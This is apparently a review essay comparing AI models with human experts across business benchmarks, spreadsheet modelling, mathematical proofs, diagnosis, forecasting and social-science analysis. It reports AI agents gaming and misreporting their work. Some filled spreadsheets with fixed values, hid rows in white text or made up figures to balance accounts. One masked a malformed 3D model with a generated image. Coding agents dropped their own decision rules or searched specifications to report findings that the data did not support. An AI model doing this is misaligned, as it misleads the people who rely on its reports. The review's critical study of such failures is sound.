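Many GDPval tasks involve little synthesis. A 2026 conference poster for *GDPval* gives the example of turning written instructions and screenshots into a reservations guide for a private golf club in Hawaii. The questions in EuroExec, a test published in August 2026, are closer to the adviser's problem.

*EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 413 questions, which 47 people with European business experience wrote from cases they had worked on. A question typically describes a company's situation in about 200 words and asks for a plan or a decision. For each question, its writer also listed five to ten points that a good answer should cover. The models answered without web access, files or other tools.

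Two experts in the field graded each answer without knowing where it came from. They scored it from 1 to 5 on five qualities, including reasoning and knowledge of the local market. They also marked it against the checklist and ranked it against the other answers. Grading the six answers to a question took each expert about five hours, so 413 questions with two graders each took more than 4,000 hours. A question counted as solved if the answer averaged at least 3 on the five qualities and met at least 60% of the checklist.

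Claude Fable 5 solved 56.9% of the questions and GPT-5.5 solved 51.3%. The other four models solved between 18% and 34%. Experts answered only 33 of the questions and solved 92.4% of those. On the same 33, Fable 5 solved 39.4% and GPT-5.5 solved 33.3%, so the gap between experts and models is wider than it is when comparing overall scores. Graders ranked the expert's answer first 74% of the time.

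The experts had a large advantage, though, because each answered a question they had written, after listing the points graders would look for. They averaged 4.33 on the 1-to-5 scores, compared with 4.04 for Fable 5. On the checklists, the experts met 94.9% of the points and Fable 5 met 54.8%. Most of their lead came from points they had decided in advance were essential.

Some of these points reflect real expertise, but others look more like the author's preferences. In one question, the head of a German grocery chain wants a one-page memo recommending one of three growth plans. The sample answer recommends improving the German stores and running a small trial in Italy. It includes a calculation showing that building 300 Italian stores would break the company's debt limit. The graders gave it credit for only about two of the eight checklist points. The checklist included the political risk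 of cutting jobs, which an experienced executive might well raise unprompted. It also included a year-by-year breakdown of investment and a comparison of labour costs with and without expansion, which the executive hadn't asked for and which would be hard to fit on one page with everything else. One grader gave the memo 5 for practicality and the other 2.

GPT-5.5 won or tied 84.9% of its GDPval comparisons, but graders ranked its answer first on only 6% of the EuroExec questions that an expert had also answered. On EuroExec, it had to beat five other models as well as the expert, and it had no tools. The biggest difference between the tests is probably how fully the questions describe the answer wanted. GDPval's task writers spelled out what they wanted, and graders considered 89% of the tasks well specified. EuroExec's question writers were told to state a goal without the steps, and an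 automatic check rejected questions that hinted at the checklist. EuroExec therefore tests whether a model knows, without being told, what an experienced person would expect, while GDPval mostly tests whether it can deliver what someone has described.

An experiment in GDPval supports this explanation. The researchers cut the requests to 42% of their original length on average, leaving out details such as where to find the data and how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context.

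*Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues, July 2026) reports much higher scores on material that looks similar. Its test, BusinessCaseBench, has 615 questions from 238 business school cases, each a detailed account of a decision that a real or fictional organisation faced. One question asks whether a hospital should promote an excellent clinician who doesn't fit its collaborative culture. The researchers used software to turn each instructor's solution into a checklist and had an AI model grade the answers against it.

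Claude Sonnet 4.6 earned 88.4% of the available credit and GPT-5.4 earned 87.2%. GPT-4 Turbo, released about two years before GPT-5.4, earned 63.9%. Fable 5, which was added later, earned 88.0%. Complete answers, meaning those that met every point on the checklist, were much less common. Sonnet 4.6 gave complete answers to 49.6% of the questions and Fable 5 to 50.9%.

The two tests define success differently, so it is a coincidence that Fable 5 succeeds on about half the questions in both. On the business cases, it had to meet every checklist point, while on EuroExec it needed only 60% of the points and a passing score for quality. Average checklist credit is easier to compare, and Fable 5 earned 88.0% on the business cases and 61.9% on EuroExec.

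Much of this gap probably comes from how EuroExec's question writers worked. They had to revise each question or its checklist until Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, met no more than 60% of the points on average. This took about 30 attempts per question. An answer also needs 60% to count as solved, so the small model usually failed the questions that remained. Some revisions would have made the problem harder, and others could have made the checklist more idiosyncratic. Patel and colleagues took their questions from existing teaching material and gave their models the full case.

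The AI grader may also account for some of the difference, but the evidence is mixed. When Arnal and colleagues tried an AI grader on EuroExec, it awarded 61.0% of the checklist points to Fable 5, almost the same as the human graders did. But it scored Fable 5 too high on the 1-to-5 scale, at 4.54 instead of 4.14.

The business-case scores also have limits. They compare a model with an instructor's written solution, so we can't tell from them how a manager or student would have scored. The graders gave credit for each point an answer covered but generally didn't deduct for false statements elsewhere in it. On finance questions, models scored 85.9% when the company was real and 70.9% when it was fictional. Patel and colleagues suspect the models had read about the real companies during training.

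### Close scores, very different failures

*FrontierFinance* (Krumdick, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the missing evidence about how badly professionals and AI agents fail. The researchers asked both to build spreadsheets that project a company's accounts, value it or analyse a takeover. Experts graded the work on ten of these tasks in detail. The professionals averaged 77.2 out of 100, GPT-5.4 averaged 70.9 and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 61.8.

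GPT-5.4 beat the professional on three of the ten tasks, by about six points on average, and lost the other seven by almost twelve. The graders also judged whether a reviewer could repair each spreadsheet or would do better to start again. One of the professionals' ten spreadsheets needed rebuilding, compared with two of GPT-5.4's and six of Opus 4.6's. With only ten tasks, the difference between the professionals and GPT-5.4 means little, but the larger gap with Opus 4.6 is harder to dismiss.

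The agents were good at extracting information from company filings and explaining it, but they often failed to connect the numbers properly. In many places they typed in fixed values instead of formulas, so the spreadsheet looked finished but didn't update when somebody changed an assumption. One agent built about 88 hidden rows in white text to imitate a standard spreadsheet function. Some balance sheets balanced only because the agent had made up a figure.

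The professionals' spreadsheets worked, but their forecasts were sometimes simplistic, assuming constant growth without justification or relying on short averages despite a visible trend. The professionals were therefore weakest at judgement, which is what reviewers usually expect people to contribute.

These models date from early 2026, and newer ones may not have the formula problems. The comparison is still useful because it measures failure on both sides. GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 have fairly similar average scores, but a buyer would have to rebuild three times as many of Opus 4.6's spreadsheets.

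### Why a task is not a job

In a review published by Epoch AI, Brand and Burnham argue that even a near-perfect score on tests like GDPval would not mean that a model could replace a professional. The model gets one complete request and produces one set of files. An employee often has to find out what the client wants, ask questions, get feedback and notice when a plan conflicts with company policy. Employees also have to pick out the relevant documents from many others, whereas GDPval tasks include only the relevant ones.

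APEX-Agents, a test of work in banking, consulting and corporate law, hides the relevant files among duplicates and unrelated projects. Its tasks take people about two hours, less than a third of GDPval's average, yet the best model in February scored only 30%. The difference can't all come from messy folders, because APEX-Agents also uses tasks deliberately made harder for models.

Brand and Burnham expect higher scores to change professional work the way coding agents have changed programming. People would spend less time producing documents and more time planning, delegating and checking. That seems a reasonable reading of the results.

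The Remote Labor Index is closer to real commissioned work. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* puts the combined value of the index's 240 projects at $144,000. Freelancers had already completed each project for a paying client, and reported spending 29 hours on average. Evaluators take the role of a reasonable client and decide whether the agent's work is at least as good as the freelancer's. They aren't the original clients and have no money at stake.

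Scores have risen quickly from 2.5% at the index's launch. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives 15.8% for Fable 5, 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. In July, Clark (2026) reported 16.1% for Fable 5 in *Import AI 464*, slightly above the figure now on the Center's page. Anthropic reports a much higher score for Fable 5.2, which suggests that the rise has continued.

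More time, software and feedback account for some of the increase. The early agents had one hour per project and little of the relevant software. The newer ones had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticised the work until it approved the result or the budget ran out.

The index is weaker evidence about analysis than its name implies. The researchers chose projects whose results people could judge by looking or listening, so much of the work is architecture, 3D modelling, graphic design, video and audio. In one project, a client wanted a 3D model and realistic pictures of an engagement ring with a different stone. Fable 5's ring was much better than those of earlier models, but the Center considered it unprofessional because the prongs holding the stone were crude. An agent can fail a project like this and still be able to write a good policy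 memo.

Results also differ on whether longer work is harder for models. On GDPval, models' win rates fell steadily as tasks took professionals longer, but on the Remote Labor Index, longer projects were no harder for agents than shorter ones. Agents still fail to transcribe music, which a skilled person can do quickly, but they can finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours.

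| Test | Human standard | Who judged | Result for a recent OpenAI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Work by the professional who wrote the task | Professionals in the same occupation in 2025; not stated for the newest score | GPT-5.5 won or tied 84.9% |
| EuroExec | Answers by the question's author, for 33 questions | Two experts in the field | GPT-5.5 solved 33.3% of those questions, experts 92.4% |
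| BusinessCaseBench | Instructor's written solution | An AI model with a checklist | GPT-5.4 earned 87.2% of the credit and completed 47.6% |
| FrontierFinance | Spreadsheets by finance professionals, for ten tasks | Finance experts | GPT-5.4 averaged 70.9, professionals 77.2 |
| Remote Labor Index | Work that a freelancer had sold to a client | Evaluators in the role of a client | GPT-5.5 passed on 6.3% |

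### Polish, and work that looks AI-made

Good presentation can win comparisons. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* breaks down the 2025 GDPval results by file type. Claude Opus 4.1 won 48% of comparisons for PowerPoint files, 46% for PDFs and 45% for Excel files. GPT-5 won 36% for Excel files, much better than its result for plain text. The Decoder suggests that graders responded to layout and visual design. Storyboard18's *OpenAI claims GPT-5 performance nears human experts across key industries* reports that OpenAI also attributed part of Claude's score to its attractive graphics.

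File type may not be the whole explanation, because the plain-text tasks tend to come from different occupations and may differ in other ways, as Patwardhan and colleagues note. A separate experiment gives more direct evidence. The researchers gave GPT-5 detailed instructions for checking its work, mostly for layout problems. For example, it was told to convert each page to an image and look for text that ran off the edge. Its win rate rose by five percentage points.

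Clients can reasonably care how their slides look, but polish becomes a problem when it hides faults that a grader would have penalised. For one bathroom design in the Remote Labor Index, GPT-5.5 submitted a convincing picture made with an image generator, but the 3D model it was supposed to show was malformed. A grader had to open the 3D file to discover this.

AI graders seem particularly likely to miss such things. The Center for AI Safety built one and adjusted it until its overall pass rate for earlier models matched that of the human evaluators. It then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while the human evaluators passed 6.3%. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it could help to compare models, but not to judge whether any of them is as good as a professional.

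Prejudice against AI could distort the results in the opposite direction, because a grader who distrusts AI may mark down a good memo after recognising its source. Even when the source is hidden, the writing style may reveal it. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person and Grok sometimes called itself Grok. On EuroExec, graders ranked the expert's answer alongside six from AI models, so the expert's may well have stood out. If so, some of the experts' 74% share of first places could come from graders recognising and trusting a person's writing.

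Neither test can show how large this effect is, or whether recognition helps or hurts the models overall. To measure the effect, researchers would have to give two groups of graders the same memo, tell one group that a consultant wrote it and the other that a model did, and compare the scores.

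## Tasks where the answer can be checked

A grader's prejudices don't matter when the answer can be checked. A proof is valid or invalid no matter who wrote it, and a patient either has lupus or doesn't. People can still disagree about whether a test was fair and which mistakes matter most, but they don't have to agree on what good work looks like.

Tasks differ in how soon the answer can be known and how certain it is. A computer can check a proof as soon as someone has written it in a formal language. Doctors may need days or months to confirm a diagnosis, and the biopsy or scan they rely on is occasionally wrong. A forecast can be checked only after the date it covers. The outcome is usually beyond dispute, but a single outcome is weak evidence of the forecaster's skill, because events correctly given an 80% chance still don't happen one time in five.

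### Proofs a computer can verify

In September 2025, Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, thought AI could help a mathematician who was stuck but almost certainly couldn't write a whole research paper that was correct and good (quoted in Willison, 2025). On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, including proofs of several famous conjectures, as Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). In November, Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. On November 23, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s.

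VP ≠ VNP is about two ways of turning a square grid of numbers into a single number, the determinant and the permanent. For a two-by-two grid with a and b in the top row and c and d below, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger grids, both have one term for every way of picking one number from each row and column. The permanent adds all the terms, while the determinant adds half and subtracts the other half.

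The determinant is far easier to compute than the permanent because its minus signs allow a shortcut that avoids writing out the terms. For a 100-by-100 grid, the shortcut takes under a million operations. The best known method for the permanent takes roughly 2^n steps for an n-by-n grid, a 31-digit number when n is 100. The theorist Leslie Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, meaning that the number of additions and multiplications it requires grows faster than any fixed power of n. This is hard to prove because a proof must rule out every possible method, including ones nobody has thought of.

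Anthropic's proof shows that the permanent needs at least about exp(c(log n)^(4/3)) operations for some positive constant c. OpenAI's proof gives a slightly weaker bound, with 5/4 in place of 4/3. Both bounds eventually exceed any fixed power n^k, which equals exp(k log n), because (log n)^(4/3) and (log n)^(5/4) grow faster than log n. Both are still far below 2^n, so the number of operations the permanent actually requires remains unknown.

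Both proofs come with versions in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026), Aaronson writes that this is considerably more certainty than a journal would normally demand. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the conjecture, because Lean would also accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. But the statement is much shorter than the proof. The proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean (Aaronson, 2026, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*), and nobody has to read them all to know that the proof is valid. Without such a check, experts can be wrong for a while. An AI proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture this autumn, but a 2019 attempt that Aaronson blogged about turned out to be fallacious (Aaronson, 2026, *Aaronson-Ambainis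 Conjecture proved!*).

The expert baseline for VP ≠ VNP is much stronger than in GDPval, where the model competes with one professional per task, because it includes everyone who had worked on the problem over more than four decades. Experts were also still interested in such problems. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (2026) describes how three computer scientists rushed to publish a milestone result of their own when rumours spread in September that OpenAI had proved the Unique Games Conjecture.

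Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a faster method for finding the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network, a problem that had been open for decades. They write that GPT-6.2 Astra generated the main ideas with minimal human intellectual intervention. The three then verified and simplified the proof.

A list of successes doesn't show how often the models fail. In 2016, the researcher Yuen proved a weaker version of one of OpenAI's results. About a month before OpenAI's proof appeared, he tried GPT-5.5 on the full problem, and it made little progress. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* (Yuen), he presumes that the new proof is correct because it has a Lean version, though he hadn't yet digested it. Only some of the 372 results released in October have a Lean version, so mathematicians have to check the others by reading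 the papers.

### Diagnosis, one question at a time

In October 2026, *Science* published a study of Microsoft's AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), software that has a language model play a panel of five doctors. One ranks the most likely diseases, another chooses tests, and a third argues against the leading diagnosis. A fourth objects to expensive tests that would reveal little, and a fifth checks the panel's work for consistency.

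The main cases are 304 diagnostic puzzles from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes how an earlier version of the study worked. The doctor or AI system starts with two or three sentences about a patient, such as a 29-year-old woman who has a sore throat, with swelling and bleeding around a tonsil, and hasn't improved with antibiotics. The doctor or system can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. An AI model called the gatekeeper holds the full case file and reveals only what each question or test would have shown. If the published case doesn't mention a test that was ordered, the gatekeeper makes up a plausible result, because "not available" would hint that the test was off track. Another model, the judge, compares the final answer with the published diagnosis and accepts it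 if the difference would hardly affect treatment.

Two AI models could therefore have distorted the result. The gatekeeper had access to the diagnosis and could have revealed it, but physicians who reviewed 508 of its replies found none that did. The judge ran on OpenAI's o3, which also powered the main version of the system it was judging. When Microsoft's own physicians regraded 112 diagnoses, they disagreed with the judge's grade on five and thought it was too strict on four of those.

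The restrictions on the doctors were a more serious problem. The 21 doctors in the 2025 version, all generalists, diagnosed 20% of the cases correctly. They could not consult search engines, textbooks, colleagues or AI (The Stack, *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*). In *AI vs doctors*, Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025) objected that these are core resources of modern medical practice.

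The published study lifted some of the restrictions. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without them, while MAI-DxO scored 83%. The system's advantage was therefore a little over twofold instead of fourfold, which is still very large. But the physicians still worked alone, and a generalist would normally consult a specialist on a case this difficult. On more typical emergency cases, the gap was smaller, with the system scoring 80% and physicians 47%.

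The panel of imaginary doctors seems to lower cost more than it improves accuracy. In the 2025 version, o3 without the panel diagnosed 78.6% of the cases correctly, at an estimated $7,850 per case. With the panel, it diagnosed 79.9% correctly at $2,397 per case, which was also less than the real doctors spent.

Dominic King, who runs Microsoft AI's health unit, defended the stepwise design in KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026): "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary." But the test of MAI-DxO did not involve live patients. Microsoft plans to test it at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, where patients will interact with the system and researchers will compare its assessments with those of physicians.

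An earlier study used records of real patients from that hospital's emergency department. OpenAI's o1 reached a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of cases, compared with 55% for physicians, according to Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026). Since o1 dates from 2024, a current model would probably do better.

It is less clear whether models are also better at choosing treatment. Andrew Parsons, a physician at the University of Virginia, argues in The Conversation's *AI is now very good at diagnosing health problems* (2026) that doctors still have the advantage. He says diagnosis means matching a patient to a known pattern, while treatment means setting priorities, often under uncertainty. However, Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reports that in the emergency study, o1 also excelled at decisions about managing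 patients' care. The disagreement is hard to resolve because good doctors can treat the same disease differently, so a grader has to judge which plan is better instead of checking it against a known answer.

Even when every answer is known, whether AI or experts do better can depend on which errors count. *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin Cancer Diagnosis* (LaGrego, 2026) reports a study in which 652 physicians and several AI systems sorted images of skin lesions into nine categories. PanDerm, a model built for dermatology, was right 72.2% of the time. Physicians averaged 65.9%, but those with more than ten years' experience reached 74.2%. Giving the model ordinary photographs and patient details as well as magnified images lowered its accuracy to 66.3%.

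On the simpler question of whether a lesion was malignant, PanDerm did better than the physicians overall. It correctly cleared 94% of the harmless lesions, compared with 65% for physicians. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on harmless and malignant lesions, was 0.82, which implies that it caught about 70% of the cancers, fewer than the most experienced dermatologists did. A clinic might therefore prefer the model if it wants to avoid unnecessary biopsies, but an experienced dermatologist if it is mainly worried about missing a melanoma.

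### Forecasts and the Brier score

Forecasting is closer to the adviser's work than proof or diagnosis, because a forecaster has to weigh incomplete evidence about something nobody knows yet. Researchers usually measure accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the adviser's memo gives the disputed savings an 80% chance of appearing:

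- The savings appear: (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04.
- They don't: (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64.

Researchers average the scores over many questions, and lower is better. Someone who always says 50% on yes-or-no questions scores 0.25, so a forecaster has to score below that to show any skill.

Squaring the difference penalizes confident mistakes heavily. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), Aaronson recalls that his colleagues were extremely confident that the exponent of matrix multiplication was exactly 2. This exponent describes how quickly the work of multiplying two grids of numbers grows with their size. OpenAI has now proved that it is 9/4, so someone who had given 2 a 99% chance would score 0.98, almost the worst possible score.

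Older models also tended to be overconfident. Margondai and colleagues cite research from 2024 in which language models usually put their confidence between 80% and 100%, whether or not they were right.

In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute published results from ForecastBench, a test that uses questions about future events so that no model can have read the answers. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments, had an average difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.081, compared with 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5 (lower is better). The institute projected from the trend that models would catch up around late 2026. GPT-4.5 is now several generations old, so we can't tell from its score whether superforecasters are still ahead.

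A few forecasts would not settle the matter. Ho's forecasts about his own job at Epoch AI come due at the end of this year. He gave models a 10% chance of being able to do each of two tasks. If none can by then, he will score 0.01 on each, where lower is better. A pessimist who had said 1% without thinking about it would score even lower.

### Does success carry over to analysis nobody can check?

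There is a good argument that skill at tasks with checkable answers should carry over to tasks without them. The same network that writes a proof can also write a policy memo. The proof checker Lean can verify a finished proof, but the model still has to choose an approach, recognise when it has failed and try another. Diagnosis also involves weighing conflicting evidence.

The Unique Games Conjecture is a good example. The conjecture is that even when some solution satisfies 99% of a system of simple equations, finding one that satisfies even 1% is as hard as some of the hardest problems in computing. Aaronson's *Podcast about the Topic* takes this statement from a talk abstract by his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had long worked on the problem. She found that OpenAI's proof relied on a bizarre construction unlike those experts had been using. Another October result answered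 a question that Aaronson and a colleague had posed in 2007, and the answer was the opposite of what most experts expected. Models that only repeated what experts already believed would not have produced these results.

Scores have also risen on tasks that computers can't verify, including the professional tasks in GDPval. Whatever makes models better at mathematics may also be making them better at these tasks.

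Success on these tasks may not carry over to others, mainly because developers can train models more effectively when they can score the answers automatically. They can give a model a vast number of mathematics problems, reward the attempts that pass the check and adjust the network to make similar attempts more likely. They can't automatically score memos about maternity units, so they have to base the reward on the opinion of a person or another model, and may reward a persuasive memo as readily as a sound one. Even automatic scoring can teach models bad habits. Margondai and colleagues cite research finding that common training and testing practices reward a confident guess over an admission of ignorance.

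A checker is also useful after training because people can use it to discard failures. To take invented figures, suppose a model proves a certain theorem once in 1,000 attempts. A company that runs 5,000 attempts and checks them all has a 99% chance of finding at least one correct proof, so an impressive proof could come from a model that usually fails. If the adviser received 5,000 memos, of which five were sound, she would have no such way to find those five, and a memo picked at random would have only a one-in-1,000 chance of being sound.

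The proof in OpenAI's paper on the Unique Games Conjecture has a Lean certificate, but no program checked the explanation, and Moshkovitz told Aaronson it was "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help". She complained about irrelevant citations and about earlier results used without discussion of why they applied. OpenAI may have cared more about the theorem than the prose, which could partly explain these problems. When Moshkovitz asked Astra about one part of the argument, it assembled a reasonable answer from claims scattered through the paper.

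GPT-6.2 Astra's record is also uneven. In November, mathematicians credited it with the main ideas for the network method, but it failed to meet Epoch's standard for an employee. The mathematicians had a precisely stated problem and ran the model at very high effort settings. Epoch's tasks also required the model to work out what the institute would consider good. A person new to Epoch might struggle with that too, so the failure doesn't prove that the model reasons badly about open-ended questions.

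The proofs make it hard to argue that models can't reason well enough for policy analysis. They are much weaker evidence that any particular memo is sound, because a memo can't be checked the way a proof can.

The adviser can narrow the problem by separating the parts of her memo that can be checked later. She can ask the model for the probability that the savings will appear and the probability that ambulances will reach the next hospital within an hour, then score both a year later. If she does this for enough memos, she'll learn how far to trust the model's predictions. She still won't learn whether it correctly weighed a longer journey for mothers against better care for newborns.

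## Weighing considerations that conflict

The adviser's memo left open how to weigh a longer journey for mothers against better care for newborns. Answering that question requires synthesis, a word people use for four activities: listing both sides, resolving a conflict that is only apparent, weighing the two sides when the conflict is real, and saying what would change the conclusion. A model can be excellent at listing the two sides but poor at weighing them, and good prose makes the poor weighing hard to notice.

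### One decision, worked through

In another invented case, a town is deciding whether to give 1,000 unemployed residents a free bus pass for a year. It has two good studies. In a randomised trial in a large city, the pass raised the share of people in work by 4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of effects that fit the data) from 1 to 7. A comparison of similar rural districts found a rise of 1 point, with an interval from −3 to 5.

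**Listing both sides** means reporting both results and each study's strengths. The trial isolates the effect of the pass better because passes were assigned at random, while the rural districts are more like the town. This takes careful reading, but the town still doesn't know what to do.

These studies don't really disagree, even though the trial's result is statistically significant and the rural one isn't. The gap between them is 3 points, with an interval from about −2 to 8, so chance could easily explain it. If both studies measured the same effect, combining them with more weight on the more precise one gives 2.9 points, with an interval from 0.5 to 5.3. People often treat "significant" and "not significant" as opposite findings, an error that McShane, Gal and Duhachek call dichotomania. They tested language models for the same error and report in *Artificial intelligence and dichotomania*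 that the models' interpretations were sometimes wrong and highly erratic. Newer models may do better.

**Weighing a real conflict** is harder. Suppose both teams repeat their studies with many more people. The city effect is still 4 points, now with an interval from 3 to 5, and the rural effect is 0, with an interval from −1 to 1. Chance no longer explains the gap, but bus frequency might, since city buses run every five minutes and rural ones every hour. The town's buses run every twenty minutes, so somebody has to judge whether the town is more like the city or the rural area, and give a reason. Averaging the results to 2 points would avoid that judgement but wouldn't give a better answer.

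**Saying what would change the conclusion** lets readers challenge the judgement. If a pass costs £300 and each extra job is worth £12,000 to the town, the scheme breaks even at 25 extra jobs, or 2.5 points. If the town will respond like either the city (4 points) or the rural districts (0), the scheme is worth buying only if the chance of a city-like response is above 62.5%. A councillor who puts that chance at 50% can then see that she disagrees about how the town is likely to respond.

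A weaker memo might read, "The city trial offers more rigorous evidence, but the rural study better reflects local conditions. On balance, a cautious, targeted rollout is justified." The writer lists one strength of each study, then draws a conclusion that depends on neither. The memo could keep the same wording if the results were reversed, with no effect in the city and a 4-point effect in the rural districts.

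### Tests a reader can apply

A reader can find out what a conclusion depends on by changing what the model receives.

| Change | Example | What the conclusion should do |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse the order of the evidence | Put the rural study first | Stay the same |
| Hint at the preferred answer | Mention that the mayor has already promised the passes | Stay the same |
| Remove a decisive item | Leave out the rural study | Move towards buying the passes |
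| Repeat the run | Same files and prompt | Usually stay the same |

Each test needs a new session, with any saved notes about the user switched off. Otherwise, the earlier context may already show what the user wants to hear. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) studied sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. They found that models mirrored a user's perspective more only when they could infer it from the earlier exchange.

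The best way to test the cautious-rollout memo is to remove the rural study and run the model again. If the model recommends the same rollout with the same confidence, the study probably had little influence on the original recommendation, however respectfully the memo discussed it.

One extra run is often too few to reveal that a model's answers vary. Suppose a model would recommend the passes in 70% of runs and reject them in the rest. A second run has only a 42% chance of giving a different answer from the first, while five runs have an 83% chance of including both answers.

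Passing all these tests shows that a conclusion is stable and responds to the evidence, but it could still be wrong. For example, a model might give far too little weight to local conditions every time. Human experts don't necessarily pass these tests either, as an experiment on immigration found.

### Stable estimates and changing verdicts

In that experiment, 73 teams of researchers used the same data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. Their estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) gave the same task to two coding agents, Claude Code running Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5. Each agent did the task 20 times from scratch, designing the analysis, writing the code and reaching a verdict without human help each time.

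With a neutral prompt, the agents' verdicts were fairly stable and close to the human ones. Claude Code found support for the hypothesis in 2 of 20 runs and Codex in 3 of 20, compared with 8 of 72 human teams. The agents' estimates were also broadly similar to the researchers'.

Alizadeh and colleagues then tried two kinds of pressure. In one, they told the agent in the prompt that it was a social scientist who believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policies. Both agents changed some of their methods, but their average estimates stayed about the same. Supportive verdicts rose to 5 of 20 for Claude Code and 4 of 20 for Codex, but these increases could easily be due to chance. By contrast, the human teams with the most anti-immigration views had produced slightly more negative estimates than neutral teams.

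The other version told the agent to explore defensible approaches and select the results that best matched the hypothesis. Claude Code's supportive verdicts rose from 2 of 20 to 18 of 20, while Codex's rose only from 3 to 5. Claude Code's estimates changed much less than its verdicts. The share of estimates that were significantly negative, as the hypothesis predicts, rose from 19% to 26%, a difference within the margin of error.

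When Claude Code reached a different verdict from similar numbers, it mostly did so by leaving out the rule that linked the numbers to the verdict. Under the neutral prompt, half of its conclusions quoted a rule it had set before the analysis, such as requiring four of six estimates to be negative and significant, compared with only 2 of 20 under the selective prompt. In one run, it acknowledged that the answer depended on which summary it used, then chose a loose count of results over the stricter test required by its own main analysis.

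Claude Code was partly doing what it was told, since the prompt openly asked for selection. The person who wrote the prompt would know that, but a minister who read only the conclusion would not. The minister could, however, compare the conclusion with the table of estimates. The town could also protect itself by fixing its 2.5-point threshold before any model sees the studies. People's conclusions can also diverge from their results. Among the 73 human teams, the share of supportive results explained only about a third of the variation in their conclusions.

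These agents are much more dependable when the method of analysis has already been chosen. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) covers 221 tasks from 54 papers for which the original data and code were available, and concludes that agents are becoming reliable at carrying out established procedures. The study leaves to later work the question of whether they can choose the right method and reach the right conclusion.

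Older models gave less stable answers. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, ran 4,946 analyses with four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5. The questions were whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin, whether AI help slows programmers down, and whether people who watch more television news hold more consistent political views. All runs on a question used the same data, tested the same hypothesis and estimated the same quantity. A separate AI auditor rejected a third of the analyses for faults such as invented results. Even among those that passed, repeat runs often produced opposite conclusions.

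These models supported the hypothesis more often when the prompt encouraged them to look for support than when it described the hypothesis as implausible. The difference was 34 percentage points on the television question and 66 on the programming question. Calling the hypothesis plausible instead of implausible made a modest difference. The newer agents showed a similar pattern. Telling them what somebody believed had fairly little effect, while instructing them to find support had much more, at least on Claude Code.

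Auditing caught some of the bias. The auditor rejected 5% of Sonnet 4.5's analyses under the neutral prompt and 48% under the prompt that pushed hardest for a positive result. But the analyses that passed were still skewed toward the result the prompt encouraged, because each could be defensible on its own.

Running more analyses therefore doesn't remove the need to weigh them. The remaining problem is a question from the February 2026 blog post *Living the metascience dream (or nightmare) with AI for science*: "What exactly do I conclude on the basis of this glorified robustness analysis?"

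### Asking for a finding

A user can get a slanted analysis without asking for one directly. Balani and Panda (2026), in *Reporting Under Pressure*, describe a 640-run study by Asher, Malzahn and colleagues that tested whether Claude Code and Codex would search for significant results. The agents reanalysed four published political science datasets that showed little or no effect. When asked for significant results, they refused and called it scientific misconduct. When the prompt described the same search as a way of reporting uncertainty, they tried one specification after another. The estimates became most inflated where the research design left the most choices open.

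Newer models have the same problem. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) gave agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero and asked them for "one compelling, defensible finding". An honest test of a hypothesis chosen in advance would come out significant 5% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result 54% of the time and GPT-6.1-Sol 88%.

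An analyst can get such numbers without faking anything. Running 15 independent tests on pure noise gives a 1 − 0.95^15, or 54%, chance of at least one significant result, and running 41 gives an 88% chance. The agents' tests may not have been independent, so we can't infer from this how many they ran, but it does show how quickly a search produces something to report. The prompt is also partly to blame, because the agents were asked for a finding when the correct answer was that there wasn't one.

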